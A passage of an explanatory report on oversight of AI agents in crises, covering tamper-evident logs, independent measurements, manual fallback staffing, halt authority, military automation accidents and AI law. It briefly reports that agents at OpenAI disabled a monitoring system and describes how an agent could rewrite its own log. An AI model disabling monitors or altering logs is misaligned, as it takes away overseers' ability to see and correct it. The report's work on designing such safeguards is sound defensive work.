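NEI, a nuclear industry group, argued that prescribed diversity made new systems so complex and expensive that it became a barrier to replacing old ones. This is partly a safety objection, since old equipment wears out and spare parts become scarce. The 2023 policy partly addresses it by letting applicants match the protection to the risk. Further changes are possible. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules on 1 July 2026 and hoped to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

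### A second type of sensor for missile warnings

The United States uses two types of sensor to detect missile attacks, so that a single cause is less likely to produce a false alarm in both. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars detect radio waves reflected by the missile in flight. Sunlight on a cloud may set off a heat sensor, but it should not create a radar echo. If each type of sensor wrongly reported an attack on one day in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years.

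A warning system can raise a false alarm even when its sensors work. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data simulating one had entered the live warning computers. The Air Force sent up fighters. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and established within minutes that the alarm was false. The military later built a separate facility so that it would not have to test software on the live system.

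On 3 June 1980, screens again showed missiles on the way, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command centres, and the sensors had again detected nothing. The alarm recurred three days later. Engineers traced both alarms to a faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent messages from the warning centre. This equipment tested the lines by constantly sending messages formatted as attack reports with zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. They changed the test messages and added checks for transmission errors.

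Both of these faults lay between the sensors and the screens. Using two types of sensor does not protect against such faults if their data pass through the same computer. It helped that officers could contact the sensor sites without relying on the faulty equipment.

A second sensor may also respond too late. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles from the United States would still have been below the horizon. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide without that evidence. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. A more cautious officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite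 warnings.

Requiring two sensors to agree also makes a missed attack more likely, just as layers of monitoring let more misbehaving agents through. That is a good trade when a false alarm could start a nuclear war. For the water company, it makes more sense to send someone to check the tank when either the screen or the lamp shows that it is low.

### Logs and measurements for AI agents

Channels used to monitor AI agents must withstand deliberate interference as well as accidents, since agents at OpenAI have already disabled a monitoring system. An agent that can edit its own log could remove the evidence of what it did.

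One protection is to link the records with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is record number n, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If an agent changes record 500 in a log of 1,000, every fingerprint from the 500th onward stops matching. An agent with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the operator also sends the latest fingerprint every minute to a computer the agent cannot reach. The agent could then rewrite at most about a minute of records without detection.

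Fingerprints reveal tampering but cannot restore a deleted record, so the operator also needs a copy of the log in storage that allows additions but no changes. A one-way hardware link can carry records to this storage without giving the agents a route into it. The NRC accepts such devices as a means of blocking outside electronic access to a nuclear plant's safety systems. Because the storage cannot request missing records over a one-way link, each record needs a sequence number that makes gaps obvious. Orders to stop the agents must travel by another route.

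The logs also need reliable clocks. After the 2003 blackout, NERC investigators struggled to work out the order of events from thousands of pieces of data because many recorders were not synchronised. NERC recommended synchronising them by satellite signal. Jamming can block that signal, so a wartime operator would also want good local clocks.

A tamper-proof log can still contain falsehoods if the agent writes the entries. At the water company, a separate program between the agents and the pumps should record each command. Staff also need to know what the commands did. If an agent reports that a station is pumping 900 litres a second and an independent flow meter shows 600, somebody should call the station. Similarly, if an agent makes payments, staff should compare its report with the bank's statement.

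Independent measurements help only if people act on them. FirstEnergy received AEP's call more than an hour and a half before the cascade began but did not act on it. A written rule could require staff to treat any disagreement between two sources as a fault until they have explained it, even when their own screens look normal. Staff must also choose carefully what to measure, because the flow meter would not detect an agent adding the wrong amount of chlorine.

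An AI monitor can read far more records than a person, but it may fail the dependency check because it shares software or suppliers with the agents it monitors. Even models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it received the stalled program along with everything else. An AI monitor can similarly inherit an error by reading the same false flood report as the agents, so it should at least have other sources, such as the flow meters.

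### Jamming, cut cables and strikes

In war, a monitoring or command channel should also be in a different region from the system it serves. A company that ran its agents in an Amazon data centre in the Emirates and their monitor in one in Bahrain could have lost both in the Iranian attacks of March 2026. Cables that follow the same route can also be damaged together. Finnish investigators blamed a tanker's dragging anchor for damage to one power cable and four data cables in the Gulf of Finland on 25 December 2024.

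One radio link and one buried cable are safer than two of either, because jamming can block radio but not the cable, and an anchor or a bomb can cut a cable without affecting radio. Xona Partners recommended satellite links for Rogers' most strategic sites, which would have helped during the 2022 outage because they don't depend on Rogers' core network.

But satellite networks have shared components too. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They then sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of customers' modems. Western governments attributed the attack to Russia. Separating the management network from customers' traffic, as Rogers later did, would not have stopped this attack, because the hackers were already inside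 the management network. An operator can limit the damage by requiring a second person to approve any command that affects every device, or by configuring the equipment to accept such commands only in small batches.

The attack also cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, most of them in Germany. Their manufacturer, Enercon, had relied on KA-SAT for this access. The turbines kept generating electricity because their automatic controls did not need the link. Technicians had to replace modems at the wind farms to restore remote access.

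## Keeping people and equipment able to take over by hand

Hospitals and power grids often can't wait for repairs the way the wind turbines could wait for new modems. If their software fails, people have to do its work until it is running again. Their ability to do this depends on four resources, each of which runs down separately.

| Stock | Example at a water company | How it shrinks in quiet years | What uses it up in a crisis |
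|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Staff can decide which pumps to run | Software makes the decisions, so staff stop practising | Tired people make more mistakes |
| Staff numbers | There are enough people to visit every station | The company cuts jobs to recover the cost of automation | People fall ill, leave the area or join the army |
| Equipment that works without the software | Valves have handwheels | New models come without hand controls | Fuel and spare parts run out |
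| Usable information | There are printed maps, settings and phone numbers | Nobody updates the printed copies | Damage and repairs make the maps wrong |

The scarcest resource limits how much can be operated by hand. Ten trained engineers with four vans can visit only four distant sites at a time, and a fifth van won't help if nobody knows where the valves are.

### A thousand units and ten people

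Suppose a company's software runs N units, such as pumping stations, and a fraction f of them fail. If each failed unit needs a hours of a person's attention and s people are available, they will finish after

T = Nfa / s

Suppose a system has 1,000 units, and each one that fails needs six minutes of manual work. If 1% of them fail, ten people can finish the work in six minutes. If every unit fails, the same ten people need 10 hours. Years of coping easily with small failures are therefore weak evidence that a team could cope with a large one.

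Setting priorities greatly shortens the wait for the most important units without adding to the total work. Suppose 50 of the units supply hospitals. If the team works in random order, these units will wait about five hours on average, and one could wait nearly ten. If the team starts with them, it will finish all 50 in half an hour and delay the other units by at most half an hour.

Skipping non-essential work reduces the total time. If 600 units can stay off, the other 400 take four hours. But if someone has to spend a minute making each of the 600 safe, that adds an hour, so the team should make those units safe only after the hospitals have water.

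Sometimes workers can't reach every unit in time, whatever order they work in. If 300 units have backup batteries that last two hours, ten people can reach only 200 of them before the batteries run out. The company then has to choose which 100 to lose, and it will choose better if it has already listed them and printed the list.

These figures assume that each unit needs attention only once. If the software stays down and every unit needs six minutes of attention every hour, ten people working without breaks can run only 100 units. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock takes 42 people, each working 40 hours a week. Waymo's remote staff had a milder version of this problem during the San Francisco blackout, when their queue of requests grew.

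### Ukraine's substations in December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies by remotely opening switches at more than 50 substations. At one company, operators watched their cursors move by themselves and open the switches, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery. They ruined the devices that carried commands from the control centres to the substations, wiped computers, and scheduled the backup power for important data centres and phone systems to switch off. They flooded one company's call centre with calls for three hours, so customers could not report outages.

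The companies took their control software offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand, restoring power within six hours. This was possible because the attackers had done little damage to the grid itself, and the switches still worked when operated on site.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training company SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, praises the Ukrainian response. It also rates the effect on the national power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of consumers. The case is good evidence that manual fallback can work after a regional attack, but an attack on every distribution company in the country would have required many more engineers at once.

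Restoring power was also much quicker than restoring the automation. More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations by hand because they could not control the switches remotely. A company that had to keep one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would need 210 people working 40 hours a week. Few companies have that many qualified staff to spare, so manual operation may work well for six hours but fail in the second week.

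SANS and E-ISAC recommend keeping spare devices and arranging help from other utilities. Spares would have shortened the period of manual operation in Ukraine. Help from other utilities is less dependable in a war because they may be under attack too.

### Hospitals without their computers

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 forced many hospitals to work without some of their computers for hours. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024) describes effects ranging from almost none to delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures. Outages at local emergency call centres also affected some hospitals. Affected hospitals switched to downtime procedures, their prepared methods for working without their usual systems, while technicians repaired computers by hand.

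Jeffrey Tully and colleagues (2025) measured the disruption by scanning hospitals' internet-facing services before, during and after the outage. Of the 2,232 US hospitals studied, 759 (34%) had at least one service stop responding. The researchers counted 1,098 disrupted services and identified 239 as directly involved in patient care, such as access to health records. Most services returned within six hours. The scans could not detect failures inside hospitals that were not visible from the internet, or show whether any patients were harmed.

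The number of technicians also limited how quickly the computers could be repaired. If a hospital has 5,000 crashed computers and each takes 15 minutes to repair, 25 technicians need 50 hours to repair them all. They can repair the 200 computers in emergency and intensive care in the first two hours if they have a list of where those computers are.

Ransomware, software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays, can keep hospitals on paper for much longer. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, studied 74 attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to compare the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local area. The abstract of the published version, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals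 and Patients* (2026), reports that attacked hospitals handled 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38%.

That increase is relative, so if three in every 100 such patients would normally have died, about four did. Looking at patients who were already in the hospital makes the comparison fairer, because ambulances may take the sickest new patients elsewhere during an attack. The result was not obvious in advance, because other research has found that American hospitals often give treatment that does patients no good, and some of the treatment they cancelled might have been useless.

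The study can't separate the effect of paper records from that of missing scans, delayed tests and overworked staff, but accounts from attacked hospitals suggest that they ran short of several resources at once. Employees of one hospital chain told reporters in 2020 that they were using paper for everything and had no access to patients' histories or X-rays. In 2022, emergency room nurses at a hospital in Washington State reportedly called 911 because they had too many patients to care for.

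Staff can record new information on blank paper forms, but they also need existing records, such as which patients are allergic to penicillin. A hospital could print a two-page summary for each patient every night. For 300 patients, staff would have to print 600 pages a day, keep them private and later destroy them, so storing the summaries on a few laptops that never connect to the network might be more practical.

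During the ransomware attacks, nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to those nearby hospitals. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) cites an earlier study of an attack on four facilities, which found that nearby emergency departments became about 15% busier. Only about 4% of US hospitals were attacked in the six years that McGlave and colleagues studied, so there was almost always a working hospital nearby. In a simultaneous failure there might not be one, and deaths could rise by considerably more than 38%.

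Manual fallbacks inside a hospital, like paper records, also can't replace outside suppliers such as blood-testing laboratories. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* describes a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company that severely disrupted care and contributed to at least one patient's death.

### Which skills fade

Skill is the hardest of the four stocks to check, because people who have stopped practising may not notice what they have lost. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much of the automation was switched off. The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft by hand quite well, even when they reported rarely practising. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without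 a map display, deciding the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

This study was small, and its participants had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, so its results can't be used to predict how someone who never learned would perform. Still, the pattern is worrying for work that AI agents take over, because agents mostly replace this kind of thinking. A grid operator may remember how to close a switch but be out of practice at working out which one to close.

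Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loss among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

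The drop is large, but the study doesn't prove that using AI caused it. The study didn't assign patients at random and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. After AI arrived, the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier patients, or the doctors may have been busier. Even the colonoscopies done with AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than doctors had found before they had AI. If AI normally helps, something else may have lowered detection for everyone. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build, although doctors could quickly become less attentive.

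Both studies suggest that approving a machine's decisions does little to keep people able to make those decisions themselves. One day a week, a water company could ask staff to choose which pumps to run before they see the AI's choice. This takes some time but puts nobody at risk. Switching off a useful AI during a real colonoscopy is harder to justify, so doctors might practise without it on recordings instead.

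### What governments now ask for

Official guidance has begun to treat this loss of skill as a safety problem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

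CISA also tells operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. It advises them to ask suppliers whether their products can work without a constant internet connection. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment.

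A separate programme, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), asks operators of essential services to be able to isolate their vital systems from outside networks for three months in a conflict while maintaining critical services. Staff would probably have to take over any automated process that runs between those systems and the outside networks. The agency acknowledges that some operators may struggle at first, partly because of their staffing levels, and tells them to keep critical services going even if others suffer.

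CISA issued its own version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it tells operators to prepare for weeks to months of isolation. They should assume that telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to their control networks. The law firm Crowell points out in *CISA's CI Fortify initiative signals new expectations for critical infrastructure resilience* that some recovery procedures need a licensing server. A company could have spare equipment but be unable to start its software because it can't reach the server that checks the license.

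*CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, July 2026), a joint guidance document, explains how to isolate systems in stages. In its example, a fictional electricity company first blocks access by remote workers, then remote access from its own offices. Next it disconnects its business computers from the equipment that runs the grid, then cuts its less important links with other utilities, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company sets the trigger for each stage in advance and keeps the plan on paper.

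A company that runs its equipment with an AI model in a rented data centre would lose the model by the third stage at the latest. Isolation would then cause the same loss of automation that the company needs to withstand, though the company could choose when it happened. This is a strong reason to keep simpler local controls, or to run a smaller model on site if staff can't do the work without one.

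Isolation also becomes riskier over time. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that staff have to carry data in on removable drives, which may be infected. It accepts that complete isolation may be impractical for companies whose sites are far apart or whose main service needs the internet, and advises them to better protect their remaining connections.

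Not every service can prioritize customers as the capacity example assumes. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport companies can serve one customer before another when capacity is short, but that water systems are not designed to work that way. A water company may therefore need more staff or more hand-operated equipment than an electricity company of the same size.

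The three-month target is demanding but reasonable, given that the Ukrainian companies were still working by hand after two months. The guidance leaves each operator to calculate how many people that would take, and many will probably find that they have planned enough staff for only a few days.

### Paying for people who are not needed yet

Suppose the company with 1,000 units hires ten extra people as a reserve, at $100,000 a year each. If everything fails, 20 people can finish in five hours instead of ten, which cuts the average unit's wait from about five hours to two and a half and saves 2,500 unit-hours of outage. If such a failure happens once in 20 years, the reserve saves an average of 125 unit-hours a year for $1 million, or $8,000 per unit-hour. That might be worth paying for a unit that supplies a hospital, but probably not for one that waters a golf course.

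Training existing staff is much cheaper. It costs $32,000 a year to give 40 employees from other departments two days of training each, at $400 a day. With 50 people, the job takes two hours and the average wait falls to one hour. This saves 200 unit-hours a year, at a cost of $160 per unit-hour.

The calculation omits some weaknesses of the cheaper plan. Two days of training a year may be enough to learn to reset a pump, but not to work out why pressure is falling across a city. The company also needs tools and vehicles for 50 people, and the other departments must be able to spare those people on the day they are needed.

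Reserves shared between companies are even cheaper, but less dependable. According to the July guidance, operators in a crisis are likely to compete for suppliers, contractors, fuel, chemicals and emergency responders. If a contractor promises the same 20 technicians to four utilities, each utility may count all 20 in its plan, but if all four call at once, they will get an average of five each. An operator should ask how many other customers have been promised the same people, and count only those who would still come if every customer called.

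Stocks of equipment and information, such as handwheels, spare parts and printed maps, cost less to maintain than a large staff, though somebody has to test the wheels and correct the maps. They are a sensible place for a small company to start, provided that it has at least a few people who know how to use them.

### When working by hand is more dangerous

Some tasks happen too fast for people to take over by hand, as Spanish grid operators found when the voltage rose before the Iberian blackout. Other tasks require too many people. A nurse can keep a patient breathing by squeezing a bag, but if forty ventilators failed, forty people would have to do this full-time.

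Even when people can do the work, damaged automation may do it better. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software loses its connection to the laboratory and makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 orders. Staff working on paper make one in every 400 orders and can handle only half of the day's 2,000 orders. The software would make two harmful mistakes a day, while the staff would make 2.5 and leave 1,000 orders waiting. The hospital should keep using the software and have a pharmacist check the orders that depend most on laboratory results.

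That conclusion holds only if staff know what is wrong. If the software has started giving strange doses and nobody can explain why, its past error rate doesn't show how reliable it is now, and it may repeat one mistake for every patient on the same drug. People working separately on paper make more mistakes in total, but they are less likely to all make the same one at once. Staff can therefore work around a known gap in what the software can do, but an unexplained error is a reason to stop using the software.

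A third option is often to fall back on simpler automation, as CISA suggests. If an AI agent that manages a city's water fails, a float switch can still start a pump when a tank runs low. Pumping this way uses more electricity than pumping under the agent's control, but it doesn't take six minutes of staff time each hour, so the staff can concentrate on the few stations without a float switch.

Handing control back to people can also be dangerous. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, one automated system compensated for another's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that made it harder for the crew to recover. Crews also received control late and abruptly. These incidents show why a person who takes over at the last moment may do worse than one who takes over early, though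 they can't show how often automation handles a fault without trouble.

With an early handover, people will sometimes work by hand for an hour because of a fault that turns out to be trivial. That hour is a serious loss for a company with ten people and 1,000 units, so it may be better to hand over the 50 most important units early and leave the rest to the software while it works properly.

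## Who decides, and how the safeguards are rehearsed, in a war or disaster

Whoever has to order a halt or a handover in an emergency faces more pressure to wait than to act. Stopping a useful system does immediate, visible harm. Suppliers may go unpaid, or an air-defence battery may stop protecting a city. The harm that the halt prevents is uncertain, and if the halt works, nobody may ever see it. Officials therefore risk blame for stopping a system that was working properly, while those who wait can usually give a reason that seemed good at the time, as OpenAI's staff could in June 2026 when they let a test continue after an alert.

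### Software, a duty officer or a senior manager

An organisation can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance who may order a halt. It can let software halt the system and leave the restart to a person, let a duty officer order a halt without asking anyone, or require a senior manager's approval.

The best choice depends largely on how quickly the harm grows. Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises 12 serious alarms a year about its payment agents, and three of them are real. The yearly cost is

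(real faults × harm per minute × minutes to halt) + (needless halts × cost of each)

Suppose there are nine false alarms and each needless halt costs $400,000. Software halts the agents within six seconds, but it also halts them for all nine false alarms. A duty officer takes five minutes and recognises six of the false alarms. A senior manager recognises eight, but takes an hour because staff have to find and brief the manager.

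| Who decides | Needless halts | Cost if a fault does $1,000 of harm a minute | Cost at $100,000 a minute | Cost at $1 million a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 9 | $3.6 million | $3.6 million | $3.9 million |
| Duty officer | 3 | $1.2 million | $2.7 million | $16.2 million |
| Senior manager | 1 | $0.6 million | $18.4 million | $180.4 million |

Each of the three arrangements is cheapest for harm that develops at a particular speed, but a crisis changes the costs. If the telephones are down and it takes a day to reach the senior manager, relying on that manager costs $4.7 million even for the slowest harm, making it the worst of the three. If false alarms become ten times as common, needless automatic halts cost $36 million.

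The arrangements also differ in how easily people can interfere with them. Pressure during an emergency can't stop a fixed rule from taking effect, but managers can press engineers beforehand to set its threshold too high. A senior manager will hear mostly from the people whose service is about to stop. A duty officer faces the same complaints with less power to resist them, so the organisation should promise in writing not to punish a reasonable halt. OpenAI's 30-minute rule protects staff in a similar way, because they must justify a decision to continue rather than a decision to stop.

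In a framework for incidents in which AI systems operate outside human control, Gruetzemacher (2026) suggests automatic breakers that reset quickly for accidents, and deliberately authorised escalation when there is an adversary. The distinction makes sense because an adversary may want to trigger a halt. But staff often can't tell an accident from an attack in the first few minutes. A workable compromise is for software to make a small, reversible cut at once while a duty officer decides on anything larger.

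### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It operated under versions of all three arrangements within a few weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot recommends targets and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist with the Patriot air defense system. The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to manage each step of an interception,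 and crews switched to automatic. The Army was very confident in the results, and after the war it cut operators' training and the experience level of its crews. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers radio queries to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working. The ministry also blamed Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training.

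Commanders now wanted a second look before each shot, so they had crews put the launchers on standby, but they left the software in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, but the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

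The second review failed because the officer either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. The standby arrangement was only a few days old. A person's approval is a safeguard only if that person understands what they are approving.

After that, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive before controllers can give that approval. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

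Crews had some reason for their trust. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine enemy missiles aimed at areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable one. It also mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so this was only one shootdown per 20,500 sorties, but it was 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. A crew could watch the system handle aircraft correctly for weeks and still face a nearly one in five chance, when it fired, that the target was friendly.

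Kahn and colleagues describe the crews' excessive trust as automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. They note that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. An Army inquiry still recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order before the F-18 was lost, for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

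### The Navy's different approach

The Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on ships and can also fire without human input. But its crews can switch on separate rules for identifying contacts, clearing false tracks from the screen, warning of threats and firing, whereas Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact and can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns crews that the identification equipment may be faulty.

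In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

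Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can have terrible accidents whether it leans towards the machine or towards people. They are right, but the contrast between the services is less clear than it seems. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. It also requires crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact does not give the correct reply. A sceptical crew following that rule would still fire when in doubt. The default for doubtful cases may matter as much as whether a person or a computer applies it.

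The accidents make it hard to believe that adding a person is enough, though there are too few of them to establish which service had the better method. Hawley argues that operators need to learn from difficult cases when the system deserves trust, and to stay in the job long enough to become good at it. In his view, a badly trained crew leaves a system fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in. *Not by widgets alone*, an Armed Forces Journal account of the Army laboratory's inquiry, lists two main recommendations along these lines: redesigning the automation so that operators have effective control, and re-examining how much expertise the job requires.

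### False trips on purpose, and overrides "for the emergency"

The false track that led to the loss of the F-18 was an accident. If an enemy could create one deliberately, a battery might shoot down a friendly aircraft, and commanders might then disarm all the other batteries. An attacker could get a country's AI agents switched off in the same way when they are most needed.

In 2017, hackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. These controllers exist to shut the plant down before an explosion or a toxic leak. The hackers seem to have triggered a shutdown by mistake, which led investigators to the malware. With that access, they could have shut the plant down at will or stopped the controllers from shutting it down in an emergency.

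One defence is to limit what an automatic trip can do. *Deployment corrections* (2023) recommends that AI developers prepare graded responses to dangerous behaviour in a model already in use, such as blocking particular users, capping the model's hourly output, or removing certain features. An enemy gains little by provoking one of these. If software may halt only a tenth of a fleet before a duty officer confirms, a provoked trip leaves 90% of it working. The drawback is that when the fault is real, that 90% also keeps running until the officer decides, which takes five minutes in the bank's case.

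The other danger is that insiders will switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them, and an emergency gives them a respectable reason to do so. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, a technician testified that the rig's general alarm had been set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew at night. A request to turn off safeguards would be more persuasive in a war, when people could argue that the checks were slowing down ambulances and should stay off until the war ended.

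A two-person rule prevents one frightened or dishonest employee from ordering such an override alone, but it also makes the override slower. If a company authorises only two people, and each has a 70% chance of being reachable in a disaster, it can reach both only 49% of the time. Authorising five raises the chance of reaching at least two to 97%, provided that one broken telephone network doesn't cut off all five. One person should usually be enough to halt an AI system, while disabling its safeguards or restarting it should take two. The company would reverse this for a hospital's ventilators, because halting them is the dangerous act.

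Overrides should also expire automatically. A 30-minute limit would have restored the monitoring trigger that MISO's analyst forgot to switch back on before the 2003 blackout. But an override that expires during a flood can stop an agent that is still needed, so staff must have time to renew it. With a four-hour limit, they would have to decide whether to renew it six times a day, and each renewal could take two busy people several minutes.

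Logging each exception with a name and a reason takes only seconds. The next morning, a supervisor can see, for example, that one department has bypassed the payment limits 14 times. Logging also makes people a little less willing to ask for an override, though it does not stop a bad one at the time.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to make AI systems stoppable. The current text of its human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, "as appropriate and proportionate", disregard or reverse the output and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias.

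The Act also includes a two-person rule, but only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as facial images. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there.

The Act is much less strict about backups. The European Commission's *Article 15* states that a high-risk system's robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which "may include" backup or fail-safe plans. A provider that makes its system robust in another way therefore does not need a fail-safe plan under this article.

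None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that the European Union put into force in July 2026 set new starting dates for the high-risk rules:

| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

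Other high-risk systems in use before the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A water company that installs an AI controller in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could run it for years without the stop button that the rules require for newer systems.

The amendments also clarify that AI used solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, but that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one. An agent that only schedules pumps to save electricity might therefore fall outside the rules, unless a bad schedule could leave a hospital without water. AI in machinery has moved to separate rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, so the protection should return there. The Act has never covered AI systems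 used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

In the United States, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 does not require an off switch, despite its reputation for doing so. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) shows that legislators deleted two requirements before the bill passed. Anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure would have had to be able to disable that control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a fallback plan every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* also notes the deletion.

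Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) still requires a company using such a system to develop a reasonable risk management policy, taking a recognised standard into account. The company can write the policy after it starts using the system, and can meet this duty with a plan prepared under federal requirements. The code's *Definitions* narrows the duty further by excluding systems such as those that answer questions in ordinary language under a policy against unlawful content.

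Both laws deal with one system or one operator at a time. Neither the EU's articles on oversight and robustness nor Montana's section specifies who may order many companies to stop their AI systems at the same time.

### How prepared governments are

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has examined that problem in two studies. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across companies' safety frameworks. They recommend defined escalation procedures and regular exercises.

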